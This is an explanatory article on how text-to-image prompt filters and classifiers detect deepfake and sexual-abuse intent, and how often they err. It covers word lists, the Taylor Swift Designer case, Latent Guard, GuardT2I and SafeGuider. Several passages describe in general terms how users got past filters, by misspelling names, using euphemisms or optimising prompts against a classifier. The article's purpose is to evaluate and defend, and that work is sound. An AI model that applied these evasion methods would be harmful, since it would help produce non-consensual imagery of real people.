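# Detecting deepfake intent in text-to-image prompts: how prompt classifiers work and how often they err

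## What a prompt filter does and how its errors are counted

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate images made with face-swapping software, and it now covers many kinds of realistic synthetic media. Companies that host image generators try in particular to prevent pictures meant to deceive and non-consensual intimate imagery (nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent).

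A prompt filter checks the prompt before a text-to-image service makes an image. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. A prompt classifier is a filter trained on examples, and it gives each prompt a score or a label. Many services also check the finished image before the user sees it. Any of these checks can err by blocking a harmless request or by letting an abusive one through.

### From prompt to picture

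Suppose a user types "A photo of Mayor Orla Venn taking an envelope of cash from a builder" into a hosted image generator. The mayor is invented.

In ChatGPT, a language model first judges the request and can refuse it before anything reaches the image model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, a separate monitor then checks all the text and any uploaded picture that go into the image tool. OpenAI describes this monitor as "trained to reason about prompt intent and content policies". Google Cloud similarly distinguishes between a Gemini image model declining a request, usually with a sentence of explanation, and a safety filter blocking the prompt. The user gets no picture in either case, so error counts have to cover both.

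A check at this point is fast if the checking model only outputs a label. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 68 milliseconds per verdict for a label-only safety model and about 10 seconds for one that writes out its reasoning first. Ten seconds is longer than some generators need for the whole image. *InGuard* (2026), from a research group at Alibaba, reports that operators who need answers in real time usually choose compact language models, whose small capacity limits their accuracy, because larger models need more computing.

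The service may then rewrite the prompt. In 2023 ChatGPT rewrote requests before passing them to the image model DALL·E 3, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists removing public figures' names as one purpose. This would turn the example into a picture of some mayor and some builder, so the user gets an image instead of a refusal. The image may not be what the user wanted, and OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning. Some rewriting is unrelated to safety. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a tool that adds detail to produce better pictures and runs by default on several versions of the Imagen model. Rewriting can add very little time. In *TIDIER* (2026), a system for repairing hateful requests, prompt repair added 0.06% to generation time, or about a hundredth of a second for an image that takes 16 seconds.

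Next, the text encoder turns the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning and guides image generation. A filter can use these numbers as input instead of the words, as InGuard does. Because the generator already computes the embedding, InGuard needs no language model of its own.

The slow part comes after that, when the image model starts from random noise and refines it over many steps. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed five generators at 50 steps each on the same type of graphics card. A full image took from 2.4 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.4 seconds on Z-Image. Their detector reads the model's internal activity at steps 5, 10 and 15 and can stop a request there, which saved 61% to 72% of the time.

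An image check can run only after the picture is finished. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that by then the service has already used the computing power, whether or not anyone sees the result. Discarding the picture and making another roughly doubles the computation, by TIDIER's estimate. The advantage of an image check is that it examines the actual image. When OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests to an early DALL·E 3, it found public figures in about 3,500 images, and the model occasionally produced them when nobody had asked for them by name. A filter that searches prompts for names cannot catch those cases. OpenAI also found that prompts its text filter had flagged as unsafe sometimes produced safe images.

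Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists filters for celebrities, sexual content, violence and hate that check both the prompt and the generated image. The filter for personal information, such as home addresses, checks only the prompt. The filter for people and faces, which applies when the customer's settings exclude them, checks only the image.

If the picture of the mayor passes these checks, the service delivers it. OpenAI attaches metadata and an invisible watermark that can later help show where the image came from. The user then chooses the caption, the audience and where to publish it.

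### What the words can reveal

Deepfake intent is the aim of making a realistic image that deceives viewers or shows a real person in a way they did not agree to. Five facts are relevant to judging this intent, and a prompt gives much stronger evidence about some than others.

| Fact | What a prompt may contain | What lies outside the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable real person | A name, an office, a famous role | Whether an unfamiliar name belongs to anyone; a likeness that appears unasked |
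| A sexual or false scene | The act, the setting, the clothing | Whether the event took place |
| Realism | Words such as "photo" or "cartoon" | How lifelike the finished picture is |
| No consent | At most, the user's own claim | The decision of the person shown |
| An aim to deceive | Sometimes a stated purpose | The caption, the audience, the place of publication |

Not all five need to be present, and people disagree about which are essential. Researchers mostly include deception in the definition. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, reviewed 826 papers and found a usable definition in 659. Of those, 94.7% covered deceptive uses and only 16.7% covered non-deceptive ones.

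The European Commission (2026), by contrast, splits the definition of a deep fake in the EU's AI Act into four parts in its guidelines on the Act's labelling rules: the content must resemble something; that thing must exist or plausibly could exist; it must be a person, object, place, entity or event; and the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful. The maker need not have intended to mislead anyone. The test is objective and depends on the message, the setting and the audience the maker could foresee. Photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deep fake but is not decisive.

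For sexual images, the most important fact is consent. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", an intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from an authentic one. If the person is an adult, publication is an offence only if they did not consent to it, the publisher intended or caused harm, the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, and the image is not a matter of public concern. Hardly any of this information is in a prompt, and publication and any resulting harm happen only after the user submits it.

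That definition requires realism, but Ding and Suresh (2025) argue in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that intimate fakes harm people even when they look fake or are labelled as fake. On that view, an intent to deceive is central to a forged news photograph but may be absent from sexual abuse, so a filter built to detect deception would miss some of the worst cases.

Ding and Suresh also explain why consent is hard to handle automatically. Any sexually explicit depiction of a child is illegal, so consent is irrelevant, and developers can draw on police databases of known material. With adults, two images may look alike and differ only in whether the person agreed, and a prompt filter cannot ask that person. The Act's removal procedure relies on the person shown, or someone acting for them, to notify the platform, which then has 48 hours to take the image down.

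Even the first row of the table is less simple than it looks, because an operator can list presidents and film stars but not every private citizen. A name like "Orla Venn" could belong to a neighbour or a character in a novel.

Three versions of the mayor's prompt bring the difficulty together. All are invented.

| Prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "A photo of Mayor Orla Venn taking a giant envelope of cash from a builder" | Cover of a satirical magazine, mocking a planning decision |
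| "A photo of Mayor Orla Venn taking an envelope of cash from a builder" | Labelled illustration for a news story about her bribery trial |
| "A photo of Mayor Orla Venn taking an envelope from a builder" | Sent anonymously to a newspaper as proof of a bribe |

The prompt for fabricated evidence has the mildest wording and does not even mention cash. The European Commission's guidelines would distinguish such pictures by their setting. A manipulated image of a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies counts as satire and needs only a label that does not spoil the work. A picture that both informs and entertains is treated as informative, so the ordinary labelling rule applies. That rule also applies to images that falsely imply celebrities did something, if they have no satirical or fictional purpose.

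A filter that reads only the prompt has no access to the setting, so it will tend to treat the three sentences alike. Blocking them all turns away a satirist and a news desk, while passing them all lets the forgery through. More training on the same text would not help much, because the text doesn't show what the user plans to do with the image.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 invented prompts a score between 0 and 1, and people who know the full circumstances mark 20 as abusive and 80 as harmless.

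| Score | Abusive prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 6 | 8 |
| Below 0.4 | 2 | 68 |
| All | 20 | 80 |

The threshold is the score above which the classifier blocks a prompt. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier blocks 16 prompts. Four of these are harmless and count as false positives. Eight abusive prompts get through and count as false negatives, or misses. Recall is the share of abusive prompts that the filter catches, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are abusive, here 12 of 16, or 75%.

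Lowering the threshold to 0.4 also blocks the prompts in the middle row of the table, six abusive and eight harmless. Misses fall from eight to two and recall rises to 90%, but false positives rise from four to twelve and precision drops to 60%.

Researchers often also report the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocks. This rate is easy to confuse with precision. At the higher threshold, the filter blocks only 5% of harmless prompts, but a quarter of the prompts it blocks are harmless. That share would be larger if abusive prompts were rarer.

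Overall accuracy shows little of this. It is 88% at the first threshold and 86% at the second, and a filter that blocked nothing would score 80%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen abusive prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Yang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's Moderation API, a general content-checking service, averaged 91.03% AUROC and 61.78% accuracy on prompts for sexual, violent and similar images. The scores ranked the prompts well, so the most likely cause of the low accuracy is a threshold that suited this test badly.

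Scores from different products do not share a scale. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), one open-source classifier ran at a threshold of 0.5 and another filter, Latent Guard, ran at its default of 9.0131. Users of commercial filters may never see a score. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes three levels, from "block most" to "block few", with the middle level as the default. Google warns that the loosest level may let through more objectionable content.

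One way to choose the cutoff is to use only harmless prompts. Li and colleagues scored 200 of them and set their detector to block a request only if at most 14 of the 200 scored as high or higher. As long as future harmless requests resemble those 200, this rule keeps the expected false positive rate at or below 7.5%. In their tests, the rate averaged 4.2%.

A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless prompts were tested. Li and colleagues set each filter's threshold to block 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. At that setting, a widely used text classifier caught about 25% of prompts for nude and violent images, many of which other researchers had written to get past safeguards. In a separate test on 1,600 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the same classifier wrongly blocked 38%.

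Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce one with little effect on the other. In OpenAI's classifier that checks DALL·E 3 images for sexually suggestive content, tuning and cleaner training data cut the false positive rate on one test set from 22.3% to 10.4%, while the share of offending images caught barely changed, from 88.9% to 88.1%.

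All these figures depend on which prompts count as abusive, and researchers define that differently. Yang and colleagues label a prompt unsafe if the image made from it is unsafe. Li and colleagues want to stop a risky prompt whether or not it produces an unsafe image. If a filter blocks a risky prompt that would have produced a harmless image, the block is a false positive under the first definition but correct under the second.

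### Why a nudity filter is not yet a deepfake filter

Much of the published research measures filters against nudity, violence and similar content. Yang and colleagues trained their detector on seven categories: self-harm, violence, shocking content, hate, harassment, sexual content and illegal activity. None of these categories depends on whether the person in the picture exists or whether viewers will take the scene for real. A perfect detector of nudity and violence could let through all three prompts about the mayor and still have a measured error rate of zero.

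A service that forbids all sexual images also forbids sexual deepfakes, so it can block an explicit request about a named woman without working out who she is or what she agreed to. A service that permits adult content has to detect separately whether a prompt refers to a real person. The broad ban also blocks nude figures who resemble nobody, and these count as false positives if the operator's aim is to stop non-consensual imagery.

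A filter can treat identity as a separate category. Google's Imagen filters list "Celebrity" apart from "Sexual" and "Violence", and a request can trigger it without any indecent content. The category covers photorealistic images of famous people but not of private individuals. InGuard also checks identity, but for protected cartoon characters. Its test prompts name five, including Elsa and SpongeBob, and also include lookalikes that the filter should allow. Its developers could write the complete list of characters in advance, which is impossible for the people a user might want to humiliate.

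Readers often can't calculate the deepfake error rate from published results. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists more convincing deepfakes as a new risk of the model's greater realism. It reports separate results for sexual, violent and political content, but its "Other" category combines "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

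## Word lists: Microsoft's image tools in 2024

A word list blocks a prompt when it contains a term the operator has forbidden, whatever the user meant by it. In January 2024, reporters traced sexual images of Taylor Swift to people who were getting past the filters of Microsoft Designer. In March, after a Microsoft engineer complained to regulators about violent and sexual pictures from the company's image generators, Microsoft blocked several terms that also have harmless uses.

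### How a list reaches a decision

Filtering software usually begins by normalising the text, which removes differences that should not affect the result. It changes capitals to lowercase, strips accents and extra spaces, and replaces punctuation with spaces. Some filters also convert digits that stand in for letters into those letters.

The software then compares the text with the entries on the list. According to Microsoft's *Use blocklists*, a guide for companies that build products on its AI models, an entry can be up to 1,000 characters long. It is either an exact match (a fixed string of characters) or a regular expression (a pattern that covers many strings, such as a word with any of its endings).

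Matching parts of words catches more variants than matching whole words, but it also flags innocent words that contain a forbidden term. An operator can reduce these false positives by combining two lists and blocking a sexual term only when a listed name appears in the same prompt. The table applies three rules to four invented prompts, only the first of which is abusive.

| Prompt | "Nude" as a whole word | "Nude" as part of a word | "Nude" as a whole word, plus "Orla Venn" |
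|---|---|---|---|
| "A nude photo of Mayor Orla Venn" | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| "A Renaissance painting of a nude Venus" | Blocks | Blocks | Passes |
| "Mayor Orla Venn on a denuded hillside" | Passes | Blocks | Passes |
| "Mayor Orla Venn in nude-coloured shoes" | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

The combined rule gets three of the four right. The shoes would need an exception, and operators who maintain lists for long tend to need a list of exceptions as well.

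Combining lists also lowers recall, because an abusive prompt has to match both. If the name list and the sexual list each match 90% of abusive prompts, and their misses are unrelated, the combined rule catches 81% (0.9 × 0.9). A rule that blocks on either match would catch 99%, but it would also block harmless requests for portraits of anyone on the name list.

Finally, the operator decides what happens after a match. The service can refuse the request, warn the user and invite them to reword it, or count matches towards a suspension.

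### The Taylor Swift images

On 24 January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread on X. NBC New York reported that they drew more than 27 million views in 19 hours, before X suspended the account that had posted the images. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* cited the Verge's higher count of more than 45 million views for a single image.

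The technology site 404 Media linked the Taylor Swift deepfakes to a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women. The group's tools included a free Microsoft image generator, according to the passage quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. 404 Media's follow-up, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, also named the forum 4chan and identified the tool as Designer, which ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Graphika, a social network analysis company, separately concluded that the images had started on 4chan in early January, then moved to Telegram and later X.

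SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) objected that other outlets had repeated the Telegram claim without confirming it, and found nobody on 4chan taking responsibility. NBC said the images' origin was unclear and noted that they carried the watermark of an older website for fake celebrity nudes. There is fairly good evidence that people in these groups used Designer to make sexual images of celebrities, but weaker evidence that they used it to make the particular pictures that went viral.

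Both companies already had rules against such requests. In a statement carried by NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media*, OpenAI said that it declined requests naming a public figure, "including Taylor Swift". Microsoft's code of conduct prohibited all adult content, so Designer's filter only had to recognise that a request was sexual.

VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* relays 404 Media's finding that users had got prompts through by altering the spelling of celebrities' names and by describing sexual scenes without sexual words. A word list is bound to miss both kinds of prompt, because an altered name is a different string of characters and the descriptions contain no sexual words to match.

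Microsoft said on Friday 26 January that it was investigating. In a further statement, quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, it said that it had been unable to reproduce the images, that its filters for explicit content had been running, and that it had found "no evidence that they were bypassed so far". It said it had still strengthened its text filtering. 404 Media then checked the gaps it had reported and found them closed.

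Microsoft's statement does not necessarily contradict 404 Media's report, because a prompt with no forbidden term passes a word list without leaving any sign of a bypass. To find abusive prompts that a word list missed, an operator has to sample the prompts that passed or examine the finished images. Microsoft did not publish how many abusive requests Designer let through before or after the change.

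Graphika's findings also suggest that determined users would soon get around the fix. For weeks, people on 4chan had held daily competitions to find words that got past the filters of Designer, DALL·E and similar services. Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, told Bloomberg that the participants saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". Requests for fake images of Swift were still appearing on 4chan on 30 January.

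X took a much blunter measure, blocking all searches for Swift's name. The block applied to searches rather than prompts, but it worked like a word list with one name and no second condition. Someone looking for concert dates got the same error message as someone looking for the fakes. X called the block temporary.

### Shane Jones and the terms blocked in March

Shane Jones, an AI engineer at Microsoft, warned the company about its image generator in December 2023. In January 2024 he wrote to Washington State's attorney general and members of Congress about a flaw he said he had found in DALL·E 3's safeguards, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*. On 6 March he sent letters to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency. The FTC confirmed to the Associated Press that it had received his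 letter but declined to comment further, according to Fortune (2024).

Jones wrote that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool, by then called Copilot Designer, until it had better safeguards, but that the company had refused, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. He also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to alert the public.

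In the Swift case, people had worked to get around a filter, but many of the pictures Jones complained about came from ordinary wording. CNBC reported that the tool had produced demons and monsters alongside terms about abortion rights, and that the words "automobile accident" had led to pictures of women in lacy clothing on wrecked cars.

CNBC found that by 8 March, Copilot was refusing prompts with "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff got refusals for the same terms, as reported in *Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts* (2024). Sean Endicott also got refusals when he asked for a picture of "a pro choice person" and then "a pro life person" for Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*. Copilot displayed a notice that some words "may be automatically blocked" and that "sometimes even safe content can be blocked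 by mistake". The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) notes that Copilot also warned users that repeated violations could lead to suspension.

Microsoft told CNBC that it was "putting additional controls in place to further strengthen our safety filters". The statement confirms a change, though the company did not list the terms.

All three terms have harmless uses. A teacher might want a drawing of rival demonstrators outside a court, and "four twenty" is also a time of day. Blocking "pro choice" was a false positive if prompts are judged by what the user wanted, although the prompt was unsafe judged by its images for as long as the model drew demons in response. Judging by what the user wanted seems more useful here, since the fault lay in the image model but the block restricted users.

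Microsoft probably used more than a word list to block prompts. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reported that a misspelt form of "pro choice" also failed. Microsoft may have listed the misspelling, used a pattern that covered it, or run a classifier as well. A request for children with assault rifles drew a differently worded refusal that cited "ethical principles", which reads like the chatbot's own reply. Endicott found that Copilot refused a two-word request for a car accident but accepted a longer request containing the same two words, although a plain word list would have blocked both.

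After the changes, CNBC could still generate images of car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces. Endicott observed that Microsoft often adjusted its safeguards only after images had made headlines. A list updated this way covers the cases that reporters have already found. In an earlier example, OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023) records that the company blocked certain terms in November 2023, after people had used its generator to imitate Disney material.

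### Why names are especially hard

The most important entries for deepfakes are names, but names work poorly in word lists because many are also ordinary words. An entry for "Swift" alone would block pictures of the bird and of Jonathan Swift, and "Venn" would block every Venn diagram. Requiring the full name avoids this, but misses prompts that use only the surname or a nickname.

A filter can also catch disguised names by matching similar spellings, such as any word that differs from an entry by one letter. An entry for "Venn" would then also match "Penn", "Vern" and "vent". Short names have many such near matches, so the filter also catches references to other people and things.

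A name can take more forms in other languages. A Russian user may write it in Cyrillic, and Czech traditionally adds an ending to women's surnames, so Orla Venn would become Orla Vennová. Chinese has no spaces between words, so whole-word matching first requires finding where each word begins and ends. An operator has to anticipate these forms for every name on the list and every sexual term paired with those names.

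The largest gap in word lists is private people. Neil Turkewitz, a former music industry executive, criticised Microsoft's January changes because they protected celebrities but might still allow deepfakes of less famous people. López G. said of the 4chan group, where Swift was not the most frequent target, that potential victims ranged "from global celebrities to school children". If an operator let anyone register a name for protection, people would still have to know beforehand that they were at risk, and an entry for a common name would affect thousands of others who share it. The operator would also hold a sensitive file of people who fear sexual abuse.

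### Why operators still use lists

Lists still have the advantage of adding almost no cost or delay, because software can compare a prompt with thousands of entries in one pass, without running an AI model. The operator can also see which entry caused a refusal and delete it if it was a mistake. Copilot's notice did not show users the blocked word. Showing it would have helped both honest users and the competitors on 4chan reword their requests.

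An operator can also add a term to a word list much faster than it can retrain an image model. CNBC reported the new blocks two days after Jones's letters. A list also stops people who type an explicit request without much thought, and a refusal with a warning may be enough to make them give up. The size of this group is unknown. The users Graphika studied were unusually persistent, so their success does not show how many casual requests the same filters stopped.

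Microsoft described one before-and-after test of Designer in its 2024 transparency report on responsible AI, though the test concerned false news and not sexual images. NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sources, prompted the tool to illustrate prominent false stories, and 12% of the 275 images were problematic. Microsoft then improved its prompt blocking, content filters and instructions to the model. When it ran NewsGuard's prompts again, the figure was 3.6%. The result does not isolate the effect of prompt blocking. It also shows little about new wording, because Microsoft reused prompts that had already exposed failures. Microsoft did not report how many harmless requests the tool refused.

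By 2025 Microsoft described its consumer filters mainly in terms of classifiers. In a report on Bing for July to December 2024, Microsoft (2025) said that it ran classifiers and "content filters" on prompts, but did not say whether those filters included word lists. It tracked precision, recall, under-blocking and over-blocking, but published no values for them. Over the six months it restricted access to Image Creator 13,687 times, temporarily or permanently, for attempts to bypass the safety systems, and it received 6,591 appeals worldwide. One person could appeal several times, so we cannot tell from these numbers how many restrictions were mistaken.

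Microsoft's services for other businesses provide the clearest evidence of word lists in current use. Their default filter is a set of classification models that check prompts and outputs, including those of image generators, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI products, customers can also add their own blocklists for OpenAI models, according to Microsoft's *Use blocklists*. For instance, a company could block prompts that name its executives, a rule too specific for a general classifier to have learned.

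## Trained prompt classifiers: SafeGuider, InGuard and the guards before them

Unlike a word list, a trained classifier can flag a sentence that contains no forbidden term. Its accuracy depends heavily on its training examples, including who wrote and labelled them and how closely they resemble what users type.

### Building a classifier: culturally offensive prompts

Developers begin by collecting prompts. *AI Tools Can Generate Misculture Visuals!* (Velugubantla, Sonani and Sathvik, 2025) describes a dataset for detecting prompts whose images would misrepresent a culture. Two journalists trained three language-technology researchers to recognise such images. The researchers then wrote 800 offensive and 800 acceptable prompts, and three language models generated more. The dataset has 7,279 prompts, about half of them offensive. One offensive prompt describes Buddhist nuns in neon tracksuits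 at a nightclub, while an acceptable one describes Tibetan monks chanting at a ceremony.

To label the prompts, the team then generated an image from each one, and two trained people judged the result. They settled disagreements in discussion with the journalists. Their agreement averaged 0.78 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Since even trained people disagreed about some prompts, the labels are imperfect, and a classifier can hardly be more reliable than its labels.

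The labelling rule matters as much as the labellers. Khullar, Velugubantla and colleagues (2025), in *HateImgPrompts*, asked journalists to look at nine images per prompt, three from each of three generators. A prompt counted as hateful if at least one image could help spread hate. In their published examples, a prompt describing a crowd protesting against the government over food shortages is labelled hateful, but one describing a president handing out food to the poor is not. A classifier trained on such labels might well block harmless pictures of protests.

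The next step turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers. A text encoder trained on a lot of text tends to give similar sentences similar embeddings, so what a classifier learns from one wording can carry over to another.

In training, the classifier multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights and combines them into a score. Software compares the score with the label, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the classifier's score for the correct label. The error is 0.11 when that score is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes change the weights most.

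Velugubantla and colleagues trained three compact language models on three quarters of their prompts and tested them on the rest. The models were between 61.67% and 66.30% accurate. GPT-3.5, a larger model that was given a few labelled examples in its instructions and no further training, did best with 73.34%. That is about 485 wrong answers on a test set of some 1,820 prompts. Always answering "offensive" would have scored about 51%.

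Further training can also help a large model. On the 9,467 prompts in HateImgPrompts, GPT-3.5 scored 64.68% without examples, 73.78% with a few examples and 81.06% after further training.

If the classifier outputs a score, its developer has to choose a threshold, usually by trying several on a validation set, a group of labelled prompts kept apart from both training and the final test. A threshold that works well on a balanced dataset may work poorly on real traffic, where the base rate (the share of all prompts that are abusive) is usually much lower. In the test on culturally offensive prompts, GPT-3.5 had 72.69% recall and 70.37% precision, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly three in ten acceptable prompts. If an operator ran it on 10,000 prompts, 100 of them offensive, it would catch about 73 of those and flag nearly 3,000 harmless ones.

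Finally, the developer should test the classifier on prompts unlike its training set. The same people and language models wrote both the training and test prompts, which makes the test easier than real use. About 65% of the prompts concern Indian cultures and all are in English, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle a request in French or about a culture that the dataset barely covers.

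### Latent Guard and GuardT2I

Two filters from 2024 were designed to handle new kinds of abuse without being retrained from scratch. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) still uses a list, but compares meanings instead of spellings. It blocks a prompt if the prompt's embedding is close enough to that of any listed concept, such as "murder". An operator can add a concept without retraining the filter.

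The filter's training data came from a language model, which wrote unsafe prompts around 578 concepts and then a harmless twin for each prompt. "A man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". The twins taught the filter to respond to the dangerous part of a sentence and ignore the rest. When the developers left them out, AUROC on prompts with synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

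With the full training data, Latent Guard classified 86.8% of prompts correctly when they contained the listed concepts and 82.8% when synonyms replaced them. A plain word list's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 54.9% with the same substitution. On two collections of prompts by other researchers, Latent Guard's accuracy was 79.4% and 70.1%, even after its developers adjusted the threshold for each collection. An operator can't make that adjustment for new prompts because they have no labels.

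Liu, Khakzar and colleagues gave the name of a newly elected US president as an example of what an operator might want to add. But they reported no separate results for names, and the filter's success with harmful concepts does not show that it can tell one politician from another.

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn a prompt's embedding back into a sentence. The model learned to do this from 10 million captions, without labels for abuse. An ordinary prompt comes back nearly unchanged. If someone has disguised an explicit request as nonsense, the reconstruction often describes what the image generator would draw. GuardT2I flags a prompt if the reconstruction contains one of 25 listed words or differs too much from the original.

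GuardT2I wrongly blocked an average of 19.26% of harmless prompts across six tests, at thresholds that caught 95% of abusive ones. The rate ranged from 0.35% to 41.67%, depending on the set of abusive prompts used.

GuardT2I's developers reported that it passed a prompt that produced a fake news picture of Donald Trump, and they suggested adding his name to the word list. GuardT2I probably missed the prompt because a plain request for a false scene has no disguised wording, so the reconstruction matches it closely and contains no explicit word.

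### How SafeGuider scores a prompt

In *SafeGuider* (October 2025), Qi, Tang and colleagues presented a filter that is closer to an ordinary classifier. They built it mainly for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open image generator. The filter first scores each prompt, then changes those that score badly.

The generator's text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a start marker and an end marker, then pads the sequence to 77 positions. The encoder produces 768 numbers for each position, but SafeGuider uses only those for the end marker.

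Those numbers work as a summary because the end marker draws information from every token before it. Qi and colleagues checked this by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much information each position takes from the others. In every prompt in two test collections, the end marker drew on the other tokens more than any other position did.

They then measured the distance between the summaries of three groups of prompts, where 0 means that two groups have the same distribution. The distance was 0.993 between harmless captions and prompts with machine-made strings of odd words or symbols, but only 0.496 between harmless captions and abusive prompts in natural language. This suggests that euphemisms are harder to recognise than strange strings.

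SafeGuider's classifier is a small three-layer network. The developers trained it on about 80% of a dataset containing 9,275 harmless captions from the web, 8,585 abusive prompts in natural language and 2,000 with machine-made strings. The classifier scores each prompt for safety. Prompts that score above 0.5 go straight to the image generator, and all others go to the second step. Scoring added 0.04 seconds to an image that took about 65 seconds.

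### Softening a flagged prompt

For a flagged prompt, SafeGuider searches for a safer version by removing tokens. It first removes each token in turn, recalculates the safety score and ranks the tokens by how much their removal improves the score. It then tries removing combinations of tokens, keeping the six most promising versions at each stage, for up to 25 stages.

SafeGuider searches for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 that still resembles the original request. It measures resemblance by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a and b are the embeddings at the two end markers. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and SafeGuider requires at least 0.5.

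In the invented prompt "A nude photo of Mayor Orla Venn on a beach", removing "nude" would probably raise the safety score most, and the rest could pass almost unchanged. SafeGuider isn't trained to remove the mayor's name, so the user would then get a realistic picture of her, clothed but still made without her consent.

Softening also protects less than refusing. The first step flagged 94.52% of the sexual prompts in I2P, a collection of prompts from online communities, and refusing those would have produced no images. With softening, every prompt produced an image, and an image detector found 83.33% less explicit content than with the unprotected generator. Across six collections of sexual prompts, the reduction ranged from 81.71% to 93.32%. A service that wants to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery may reasonably prefer to refuse.

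The search also takes time. In a test on harmless and sexual prompts, SafeGuider raised the average time per image from 64.98 to 76.85 seconds.

### Misses on familiar, unfamiliar and reworded prompts

Qi and colleagues tested the first step on held-out prompts from the training sources and on prompt collections from other sources. The table shows the share of abusive prompts that the first step missed.

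| Abusive prompts | Sources used in training | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language, sexual | 2.05% | 2.78% and 5.48% |
| Natural language, other harms | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Machine-made strings, sexual | 1.12% | 0.01% and 0.46% |

The highest figure, 5.48%, is for the sexual prompts in I2P. The 2.78% is for SneakyPrompt, a collection in which software had replaced sensitive words to get past filters. These results are considerably better than Latent Guard's on unfamiliar collections, although the two teams used different measures and prompts. SafeGuider also worked with newer generators, missing 5.37% of the sexual I2P prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 6.44% on FLUX.1. The classifier had to be retrained for one of FLUX.1's two text encoders.

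The researchers then let an attacker with full knowledge of SafeGuider optimise prompts against it. At most 1.84% of the prompts both passed the filter and produced nudity. When the optimisation aimed only at passing the filter, 7.34% got through, but only 13.33% of those still produced nudity, because removing the signs of a sexual request tended to remove the sexual content too.

That protection may not extend to deceptive images. A prompt like the one for the mayor taking an envelope is already mild, so the user does not have to weaken the picture to get past a filter trained on sex and violence.

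A classifier that resists the rewording in these tests may still fail against other kinds. *AEIOU* (2024), which describes another defence, warns that a filter robust to one family of attacks may fail against prompts made by a different method. Qi and colleagues used fixed collections of prompts and automatic optimisation, but did not test prompts that people reword by hand after each refusal, as the 4chan users did with Designer.

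### Who blocks harmless prompts?

SafeGuider's developers also ran several filters on two sets of harmless captions, one from the web and one written for the photographs in COCO, a widely used image dataset. The table shows those results alongside the filters' misses on two collections of sexual prompts, because neither kind of error means much alone. The SafeGuider results cover only its first step.

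| Filter | Web captions let through | COCO captions let through | I2P sexual prompts missed | SneakyPrompt missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider, first step | 99.30% | 99.85% | 5.48% | 2.78% |
| GuardT2I | 27.17% | 52.34% | 25.46% | 6.50% |
| NSFW Text Classifier (open source) | 70.60% | 64.87% | 25.00% | 6.67% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 99.00% | 99.00% | 91.00% | 33.00% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 98.00% | 99.85% | 82.00% | 19.00% |
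| Amazon Comprehend | 96.00% | 98.75% | 85.00% | 24.00% |

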